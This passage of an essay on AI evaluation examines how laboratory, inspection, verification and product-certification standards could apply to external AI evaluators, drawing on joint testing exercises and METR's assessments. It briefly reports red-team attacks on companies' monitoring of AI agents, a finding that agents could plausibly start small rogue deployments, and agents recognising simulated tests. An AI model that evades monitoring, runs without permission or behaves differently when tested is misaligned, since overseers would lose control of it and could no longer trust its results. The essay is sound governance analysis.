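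One option is to define the quantity as the success rate with a stated set of tools and budget. Then A and B are both right, but they have measured different things, and the regulator must decide which set-up matters. If the regulator instead wants to know the model's best possible performance, A has to estimate how far its result falls short of it, and no general formula exists for doing so. An evaluator can at least try several set-ups and report the spread of results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to record every change they make to a protocol and its effect on the results. It also warns of the opposite error, in which evaluators tune the set-up so closely to the test that the score overstates the model's ability.

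### Comparisons between laboratories

The same network has run three joint exercises, which provide the best available evidence on whether different evaluators get the same answer. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with government bodies from ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name in late 2025.

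The pilot of late 2024 came closest to proficiency testing. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Their results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, initially differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on the model's output length. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8 ± 0.6% for the UK and 96.4 ± 0.5% for the US.

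Comparisons between laboratories are meant to catch faults like this one. A single institute would have had little reason to suspect the 89.9% figure, and repeating the test would not have exposed the fault. The corrected results may still not agree in the strict sense. The institutes do not define the ± figures in their account. If these are expanded uncertainties, En for the British and American results is just over 2, and if they are standard uncertainties, it is just over 1.

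On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions without examples and obtained a score of 73.3 ± 0.4. Singapore added four examples and obtained 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent more time improving its prompt, and obtained 82.7 ± 0.3. En between the British and American results is about 19 or about 9, depending again on what the ± means. As in the invented example, the stated uncertainties were much smaller than the effect of the prompt.

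Later exercises were larger but compared laboratories less directly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 exercise in which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten. Japan repeated the Japanese test and Australia repeated the Mandarin one, in slightly different computing environments. For most languages, the exercise therefore compared people's judgements of one laboratory's output, not the output of different laboratories.

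In the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Human annotators decided whether each agent had behaved safely, and two other AI models judged the same records. One judge model disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance about whether it was harmful to send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

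Errors of this size can be much larger than the sampling uncertainty. In the invented example, a grader that missed one success in five would have recorded 44 successes when there were really 55, and the model's true rate of 27.5% would have been over the limit. A laboratory that uses an AI model as a grader would have to validate it against human judgement for each language and type of task, and include the remaining error in its uncertainty estimate.

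In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on hacking puzzles. They made ten attempts at each puzzle and varied the settings to see which ones mattered. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the 79 puzzles in the Intercode benchmark, and the other did so for 57%. A laboratory that attempted each puzzle only once could easily get a different score if it repeated the test. Uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

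New prompts had no significant effect on success rates overall. Doubling the text allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) made almost no difference to one model's results on the harder benchmark, Cybench, even though the model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Seah and colleagues caution that more capable models may respond differently. Because prompting had a ten-point effect in the pilot, these results suggest that laboratories can't apply a standard correction for elicitation and have to measure its effect for each model and test.

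The agents also ran into faults in the test environment. A search for error messages found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A better agent might have found the right file, but the fault probably lowered the scores. ISO/IEC 17025 counts software as equipment, so it would be reasonable to expect an accredited evaluator to show that a person or an agent can solve each task in the environment as built.

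Written reports also need review. In the analysis by Seah and colleagues, higher randomness settings reduced the success rate of the model they call E and did not affect model F, but their list of key findings reverses the two models. A second authorised reader in an accredited laboratory ought to catch this sort of error before release.

Setup errors will happen in complicated tests, and a laboratory can handle them properly by disclosing them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra starting access, which made the task easier. Readers who know this can treat the result with more caution. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory would also have to judge how much the error affected the result and whether to repeat the work.

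None of the three exercises was a proficiency test in the full sense. During the pilot, the institutes met weekly and debugged their code together, which was better for learning but gives less evidence of how each would have performed alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint exercise published by the network, although Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* describes a smaller follow-up with one partner.

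A proper proficiency testing scheme seems feasible, though laboratories can be accredited before one exists. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests for individual evaluators, run by providers that follow ISO/IEC 17043, with some test cases hidden among routine work so that evaluators don't know when they are being tested. A scheme for laboratories could start with open-weight models, since every laboratory could then test the same model.

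### Does the method support the claim?

Kalkar and colleagues object that an evaluator may apply a method correctly, and prove it, even though the method cannot support the claim people draw from the result. Better laboratory practice would not solve this problem. They argue that a method's credibility should rest on evidence of what it can assess, under which conditions and with what limits, and that wide use and professional acceptance are not enough. They point to forensic science, where reviewers have re-examined whether established techniques have empirical support, and to nuclear regulation, where developers compare computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data.

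The cybersecurity benchmarks Intercode and Cybench both consist of hacking puzzles, and the same institutes ran them with the same settings. Model E solved about 67% of the Intercode puzzles and 10% of the Cybench puzzles. The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any other variable in the analysis. A laboratory could report either number accurately, with a proper uncertainty, and the reader would still not know how dangerous the model was to a real company.

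Defenders of ISO/IEC 17025 can fairly reply that the standard also requires laboratories to validate any method they develop or modify. This requirement would apply to some current AI evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues describe how OpenAI changed a published benchmark on laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions when it tested its o3 model. OpenAI argued that this made the test harder and more realistic, and it may well have been right. But an accredited laboratory that made the same change would have to show that the new version worked, including its grading, and could not rely on the original's reputation.

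I think this reply works only for modest claims. If a laboratory states that its method measures the success rate of a given model version on Intercode, with given tools, it can validate the method by checking the environment, the grader and the repeatability of the results. An assessor with the right background could follow that evidence. A claim that the model could not help an amateur break into a hospital's network is much harder to support. Validating a method for that use would require comparing test scores with what amateurs achieve with and without the model, on realistic targets, for enough models to establish a pattern. An evaluator with a few weeks before a product launch can't do this.

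ISO/IEC 17025 also allows a laboratory to avoid the question of whether a test measures something important. The laboratory can define the test's intended use narrowly, as with "lead in a water sample", and leave the reader to draw the dangerous inference. With a published benchmark, the burden of answering that question falls on the benchmark's developers, who may never have intended it for regulation.

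Unlike metals or water, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. In the fraud and leakage strand, Seah and colleagues found at least two English-language cases for one agent, and five for the other, where the agent appeared aware that its surroundings were simulated. One agent went along with a request to create a fake identity and added that such simulations should be used responsibly. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a high safety score may not carry over to real use, however precisely the laboratory measured it.

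Accreditation would still help by making evaluators write down the intended use and show their evidence, so that a gap between the test and the claim was easier to see. Closing that gap takes work by others. Kalkar and colleagues propose that research bodies and measurement institutes carry out shared validation studies, and that evaluators disclose when no validated method exists for a question. This division of work resembles water testing, where a laboratory doesn't have to prove for itself that lead is harmful.

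### Access on the developer's terms

A laboratory normally tests whatever the customer sends, so depending on a developer for the model does not in itself breach ISO/IEC 17025. But unlike a water sample, which stays in the laboratory, a closed model usually stays on the developer's servers, and the developer decides which version the evaluator sees, for how long, and whether the evaluator can examine its internal workings.

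Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that some developers withheld model details and set very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring independent evaluators into their companies with employee-like access, but disputes over publication soon followed. Adan and colleagues write that evaluators who can only send questions and read answers cannot properly examine many properties relevant to safety.

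A lack of money and computing power also limits external evaluators. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that all relied on temporary resources. AfroBench used free credits from two providers, and IrokoBench combined five short-term sources of support. Even within the international network, they found no record that Canada or Kenya had run the models in any joint exercise. Evaluators in this position may design excellent tests but be unable to repeat them, and a laboratory that can't repeat a test will struggle to investigate a complaint about its results.

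An accredited laboratory could meet the letter of the standard under poor conditions by describing the model as received, listing what it could not examine and limiting its conclusions accordingly. This is honest, but it does not improve the evaluator's access. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators should be free to return a finding of insufficient evidence, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information. ISO/IEC 17025 is compatible with such a finding, but whether it has consequences for the developer depends on the law or contract under which the test is done.

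### Test methods and a possible first scope

An accreditation body assessing an AI evaluator would have some guidance, most of it new. In January 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

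The international network built on that draft in its guidance of July 2026. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, to inspect test items by hand where they can, to consider whether the model has already seen the questions, and to check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. These steps correspond closely to validation under ISO/IEC 17025. But the guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out the tests on which judgements about serious risk often depend: agent tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and measures of how a model tends to behave.

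Other proposals are broader but less settled. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for designing tests around an AI system's real-world effects. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose examining the validity, reliability and reproducibility of each evaluation alongside its results. They would also void a benchmark result if the model had probably already seen too many of the questions. They have not yet validated the framework in practice.

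In April, the Singaporean agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG announced in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) that Singapore had proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) of generative AI. The agencies expect the standard to make results easier to reproduce and compare. If it contains procedures detailed enough for a laboratory to follow, accreditation schedules could cite it as they cite published methods for lead in water. If it sets out only general principles, each laboratory will still have to write and validate its own procedures.

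Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that no criteria or institutions yet existed for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. But ISO/IEC 17025 applies to every field of testing, so an accreditation body could assess a laboratory for a particular AI test without waiting for AI-specific criteria.

A sensible first scope would be narrow. It might cover the accuracy of text-based language models on named benchmarks, using automated grading that the laboratory has validated and model versions that the developer has fixed for the duration of the test. Benchmarks lose their value once models score near the maximum, so a flexible scope would suit the field better than a fixed one. It would let the laboratory replace the benchmark with a harder one of the same type after validating it. Agent tests could be added to the schedule once laboratories can show that their environments work and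 that another laboratory gets the same result with the same model and protocol.

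## Which parts of an external evaluator's work are not testing?

Much of external evaluators' work produces judgements rather than measurements. For the period from October 2025 to November 2026, METR's *Updates* lists two evaluations of models before release, two attempts to defeat companies' internal monitoring, and five reviews of risk reports that Anthropic had written about its own models. ISO/IEC 17025 suits the model evaluations fairly well but suits the reviews badly, because a reviewer who weighs an argument has no test item and no measurement method to validate. ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection, and ISO/IEC 17029, for validation and verification, fit the reviews better.

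### From benchmark runs to work inside the company

Running fixed tasks on a named model is clearly testing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models on skills relevant to AI research. They published their methodology, their robustness checks and an appendix on how they estimated task difficulty, so another laboratory could try to repeat the work.

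Open-ended red teaming is harder to repeat. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing similar work at OpenAI. If a red team finds a vulnerability, the company can confirm it by repeating the attack, but a failure to find any is much weaker evidence, because the outcome depends on who was trying and for how long. A laboratory could turn the successful attacks into a proper test by running them against every new version of the system, but the test would cover only attacks that somebody had already thought of.

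An evaluator reviewing a risk report examines the developer's reasoning. Anthropic's first such report argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and said that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

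An assessment from inside a company can combine testing with other work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. Test results informed this conclusion, but METR also had to use judgment, because no formula converts test results into terms like "plausibly" or "highly robust".

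### The assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

The judgement is even more visible in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They saw internal data that included computing power for each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

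Some of the work was calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

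METR then had to interpret these numbers and the other evidence it had seen. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A water laboratory reports a lead level as a measurement, whereas Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes METR's main estimate to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the project.

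Outsiders can't retrace this judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second evaluator would need Anthropic's permission to examine it and check whether they interpreted it the same way.

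### The review of the August risk report

As part of the same project, METR checked a public statement by Anthropic. The company's August 2026 risk report had acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the company added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

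The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly attributable to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and reads its results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed.

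METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Comparing 1.97 with a threshold of 2 raises the same problem a laboratory faces when a lead reading is 9.5 µg/L and the limit is 10. The answer depends on the decision rule. Under simple acceptance, 1.97 counts as below 2. With any reasonable guard band, the uncertainty is far too large to state that the result is above or below 2.

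### Inspection under ISO/IEC 17020

Because inspection can rest on professional judgement, ISO/IEC 17020 sets detailed requirements for inspectors' competence. Under the 2012 edition, inspectors must understand how the items they inspect are made and used and what defects can occur. The inspection body must train them, monitor their work and pay them in a way that does not influence their findings. It must also verify the integrity of any information that others supply for the inspection, which would be hard for an evaluator that gets nearly all its data from the developer.

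A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 appeared on 27 March 2026, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, and accredited bodies have three years to adopt it. INAB, the Irish accreditation body, lists a documented risk analysis and formal controls on data and software among the main changes. NATA's *Specific Accreditation Guidance ISO IEC 17020 2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) also lists expanded requirements for equipment and traceability. Evaluators who analyse a company's records with AI tools would need to pay close attention to the software controls.

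The 2026 edition also changes how inspection bodies declare their independence. The 2012 edition has three types:

- A Type A body is independent of the parties involved. It may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, although there is an exception for items it needs for its own operations.
- A Type B body is a separate part of an organisation that does some of those things, and it inspects only for that organisation.
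- A Type C body may belong to such an organisation and also inspect for outside customers, if it keeps inspection adequately separate from its other work.

European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* describes the reduction to two inspection body types, Type A and Type non-A, as the main change in the revision. Type non-A replaces Types B and C. A developer's internal safety team could in principle be accredited as a non-A body, so a regulator that wants an outside inspector has to specify Type A.

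An accredited inspection report assures the reader that a body with recognised competence examined a particular item at a particular time and reached the stated finding. It does not assure the reader that a second inspector would have agreed. An inspector also needs a requirement to inspect against, and METR's estimate of the speed of acceleration involved none. An inspector could assess whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold if a regulator asked, but would have to rely heavily on judgement to interpret words such as "expect" and "plausibly".

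### Validation and verification under ISO/IEC 17029

Verification checks information that the client has declared, according to European Accreditation's *Question 41.8 ISO/IEC 17029 Validation and Verification* (2021). METR's review of the August risk report fits this description well because Anthropic had declared the speed-up to be below 2, but METR's own estimate does not, since Anthropic never claimed it.

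ISO/IEC 17029 is generic, so nobody can apply it without a programme for the specific kind of claim. The programme sets out the detailed rules, the process and the competence that verifiers need, according to BSI's *Conformity assessment general principles and requirements for validation and verification bodies*. It can also define levels of assurance. In fields such as greenhouse gas reporting, a verifier who gives reasonable assurance has gathered enough evidence to state that the claim is materially correct. A verifier who gives limited assurance has done less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

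BBSQ's *DBNS ISO/IEC 17029:2019* (2022), a draft Bahamian adoption of the standard, sets out the steps of the process in order. Verifiers gather and assess the evidence, and people who took no part in that work review it. The body then decides whether to confirm the claim and issues a statement. It must also have procedures for appeals, complaints and facts that emerge after the statement is issued. If a verifier had confirmed "not yet by a factor of 2" in August and seen new internal data in October, it would have had to consider whether the statement was still valid.

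ISO/IEC describe the verifier's statement as normally a one-off attestation, based on the information available at the time. Unlike a certifier, the verifier does not usually return for surveillance. The verifier may not be an outsider, because IEC (2019) allows first, second and third parties to do the work. However, the standard requires impartiality and bars a body from both advising a client on a claim and verifying it.

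Verification is limited because the client chooses what to claim. A verifier might have found "not yet by a factor of 2" consistent with a central estimate just below 2, but readers still would not have learned how close the estimate was to 2. A good programme could reduce this problem by requiring companies to state their uncertainty and cover a fixed list of topics.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of verification. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Outside investigators should therefore concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publication would also help outsiders tell competent evaluators from overly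 friendly ones. Cotra's example is METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, for which METR published a methodology appendix but not its prompts or code.

This is a good argument against verifying a statement such as "the risk is very low", but it applies less to narrower claims. A verifier could check whether a company's monitoring covered all the agents it said it covered, or whether a published speed-up matched the internal figures, without waiting for a mature science of AI risk. METR's reviews suggest that even a weak argument can be worth checking, because the reviewer can explain exactly where it fails.

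The table gives the closest standard for each kind of work. Nothing in it means that METR or any other evaluator holds the accreditation.

| Work | Example | Closest standard | What an accredited report would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark run | METR's tests of public models | ISO/IEC 17025 | This model version got this score by this method |
| Open-ended red teaming | Three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's monitoring | ISO/IEC 17020, if there is a requirement to judge against | Competent people found these weaknesses in the time they had |
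| Review of a risk report | METR's review of Anthropic's August report | ISO/IEC 17029 | The evidence does or does not bear out the developer's claim |
| Assessment against a threshold | Whether Anthropic has reached its acceleration threshold | ISO/IEC 17020 | In the inspector's judgement, the company has or has not reached it |
| Investigation of an open question | How fast AI is accelerating research | None of these | Depends on the published evidence and the investigator's reputation |

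### The proposal for frontier AI audits

Some proposals would combine several of these activities in one engagement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would have secure access to non-public information and would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

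Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them, and their conclusions are mainly about the properties of a particular system. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

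ISO/IEC 17029 allows for levels like these, because it leaves levels of assurance to the programme. They would help in a case like METR's acceleration assessment, where the evaluator had unusual access but took most of its evidence from the company's own records. The proposal also addresses how quickly a finding goes out of date. It is stricter than the usual one-off statement, because auditors would attach conditions to each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when a condition no longer held.

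Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiers and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Several contributors work at organisations that already evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a stake in the rules.

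Much of the research published as AI auditing looks more like research on evaluation than formal audit. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. Of these, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised an approach rather than applying an existing one. The review also found large gaps between this literature and practice in aerospace, where auditors are independent, follow a standard or certification framework, and test the whole system when the requirement concerns the whole system. The searches missed all of the METR work described above because they ended in November 2024 and covered only one kind of audit.

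### Embedded evaluators and independence

Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

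Gyges dismisses the comparison with banks, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that any authority it has there lasts only as long as the company wants it to. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

METR would probably do well against ISO/IEC 17020 on ownership and funding. It doesn't build or sell the models it evaluates. It took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's AI, mostly for data analysis. In August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Most accredited inspection bodies depend on fees from the companies they inspect, so in this respect METR is more independent than the standard requires.

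Personal and working relationships are a bigger difficulty. Both standards treat them as risks to impartiality that a body must manage, and disclosure alone does not remove them. In its account of the four-company assessment, METR wrote that the need for good relations with companies influenced its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Companies could also withdraw without public notice before they approved the use of their private information. METR stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators are this candid. An accreditation assessor would still have good reason to ask who decided which claims to drop, and whether anyone without a stake in the relationship reviewed that decision.

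Anthropic names the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the partnership as creating a full-service evaluation practice. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A consultancy could meet those criteria and still not qualify as a Type A inspection body if it also supplied or installed the developer's models for its clients. It might qualify as a non-A body if it kept its inspectors separate from that business. Under ISO/IEC 17029, it could not help a developer write a safety claim and then verify that claim.

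Kalkar and colleagues write that tensions over publishing findings threaten the independence of the embedded evaluators. Publication terms have improved in some ways. Companies used to have the right to approve certain METR reports before publication, but they did not have it for the four-company report. Anthropic can still require redactions.

Accreditation would not settle this dispute. Both standards protect the client's confidential information, and neither gives an inspector or verifier a general right to publish. A body could therefore meet every requirement for independence and still deliver a report that the public never sees. Anyone who wants publication must secure it through a contract, a verification programme or a law. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the public gets a summary or redacted version, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive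 the full report.

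## What does product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 add to a test result?

Product certification adds a decision about whether the product meets a standard, and usually a duty to keep checking that it still does. A laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 can report that a kettle's handle reached 61 °C. A product certifier accredited to ISO/IEC 17065 decides whether that type of kettle meets a safety standard. If it does, the certifier issues a certificate in its own name, and withdraws it if later kettles don't meet the standard. External evaluators of AI models mostly do the laboratory's job, and the developer decides whether the results are good enough for release.

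### From written requirements to a certificate

The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) from IAS, an American accreditation body, goes through the standard clause by clause. A certifier works under a certification scheme, which sets the rules and procedures for one kind of product. It judges products only against requirements written in standards or similar documents. If a requirement needs interpretation, impartial people with the right technical knowledge must provide it. A certifier must decline work on products it lacks the competence to handle.

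The evaluation can combine testing, inspection and audits. Tests must meet the relevant requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, whether the certifier runs them itself or hires a laboratory. ISO/IEC 17065 doesn't require the laboratory to be accredited, although many schemes do. Even the client's own laboratory can do the tests if the certifier manages the work closely enough to have confidence in the results and keeps records that justify that confidence. In principle, an AI developer's internal evaluations could therefore count towards a certificate.

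Someone who took no part in the evaluation then reviews all the results. ANAB advises that this reviewer needs the complete evaluation information and cannot carry out a review from an existing certificate alone. For example, a certifier could not have based a decision on the published version of METR's acceleration assessment, because Anthropic had removed much of the evidence. The certifier's reviewer would have needed the same access as METR.

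The certification decision must be made by someone who did not evaluate the product, though this can be the person who reviewed the evaluation. An evaluator who has spent months with a developer's engineers may find it hard to fail their product, and may not notice gaps in the evaluation. The certifier can hire others to do the testing but remains responsible for the decision.

ISO/IEC 17065 is stricter about independence than ISO/IEC 17025, under which a manufacturer's own laboratory can be accredited. A product certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain the products it certifies, or help its clients to do so. It also needs a mechanism, often a committee, through which people with different interests can advise it on its impartiality. If management ignores this advice, the committee can go to the authorities or the accreditation body.

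The certificate identifies the client, the scope and any expiry date. The client must agree to tell the certifier promptly about changes that could affect conformity. Surveillance is compulsory if the client puts a certification mark on continuing production, and otherwise depends on the scheme. If the certifier withdraws a certificate, it must also correct its public information so that nothing suggests the product is still certified.

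Failed certifications are much less visible than successful ones. When a certifier refuses a certificate, it gives its reasons to the client, and confidentiality rules cover most of what it learned. It must at least tell the public, on request, whether a particular certificate is valid. A scheme for AI models would need its own rule for the public to learn that a model had failed.

### How much the certificate covers

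A certificate based on one sample supports a much weaker claim than a certificate backed by years of checks. ISO/IEC 17067, a guide to designing certification schemes, sorts schemes into types by how the certifier examines the product and what surveillance follows (ISO, 2013). The last column of the table lists what each type could mean for an AI model.

| Type | What the certifier does | Possible equivalent for an AI model |
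|---|---|---|
| 1a | Examines one or more samples, with no surveillance | Test one frozen version |
| 1b | Certifies a whole batch | Test one open-weight file and certify every identical copy |
| 2 | Adds samples taken from the market | Query the public service through anonymous accounts |
| 3 | Adds samples from the factory and checks on production | Test versions inside the company as they are about to ship |
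| 4 | Combines checks on production with samples from the factory, the market or both | Test inside the company and through the public service |
| 5 | Adds audits of the management system | Also audit the developer's AI management system |
| 6 | Certifies a service or process | Certify how the developer tests and releases its models |

Types 2 to 5 address the risk that a manufacturer submits a carefully built prototype and then sells something worse. Anonymous queries would address the same risk for AI, since a developer could not easily give the certifier special treatment without knowing which account was the certifier's. They would not help if the model itself recognised the test.

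ISO and IEC are revising the guide to cover all kinds of conformity assessment. The 2025 draft has annexes on schemes that include testing, inspection, or validation and verification, and on schemes that assess several kinds of object. Such schemes would suit AI, where a test of a model and an audit of its developer may both be useful. The revision had reached the final approval stage by mid-2026.

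### The EU's Common Criteria scheme

EUCC, the European Union's scheme for the security of products such as smart cards, chips and network equipment, is a full example of ISO/IEC 17065 applied to technology. It uses Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires the laboratory and the certifier to operate independently. The laboratory is accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, with extra requirements for security testing, and the certifier is accredited to ISO/IEC 17065. The scheme has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". For "high", both bodies also need authorisation from the national cybersecurity authority. Manufacturers cannot assess their own products at either level.

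The laboratory writes a technical report, and the certifier checks that the evidence supports the report and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly. In January 2026, for example, the private certifier TrustCB certified software on NXP secure chips that TÜV Informationstechnik had evaluated. The two functions can still share a brand, as at atsec, which completed more than 238 evaluations under three European national schemes and now has a certification body with its own EUCC projects.

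The scheme started small and is growing. The *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, records that EU countries notified 16 laboratories and 8 certifiers during 2025, and that 16 certificates were published. By October 2026, ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* listed 112 certificates, many of them for smart cards, passport chips and similar products.

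Estimates of how long certification takes vary widely. Bauer Group's *European Cybersecurity Certificate (EUCC)*, a company's compliance guide, suggests about 12 to 24 months in total, including 6 to 12 for the evaluation and 2 to 4 for the certifier's work. CCLab's *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months*, a laboratory's advertisement, offers a much faster evaluation at a middling level of rigour, but the advertised time covers only the evaluation, and a manufacturer with incomplete documents would probably take longer. Prices are even harder to compare, because ISO/IEC 17065 doesn't require certifiers to publish more than general information about their fees.

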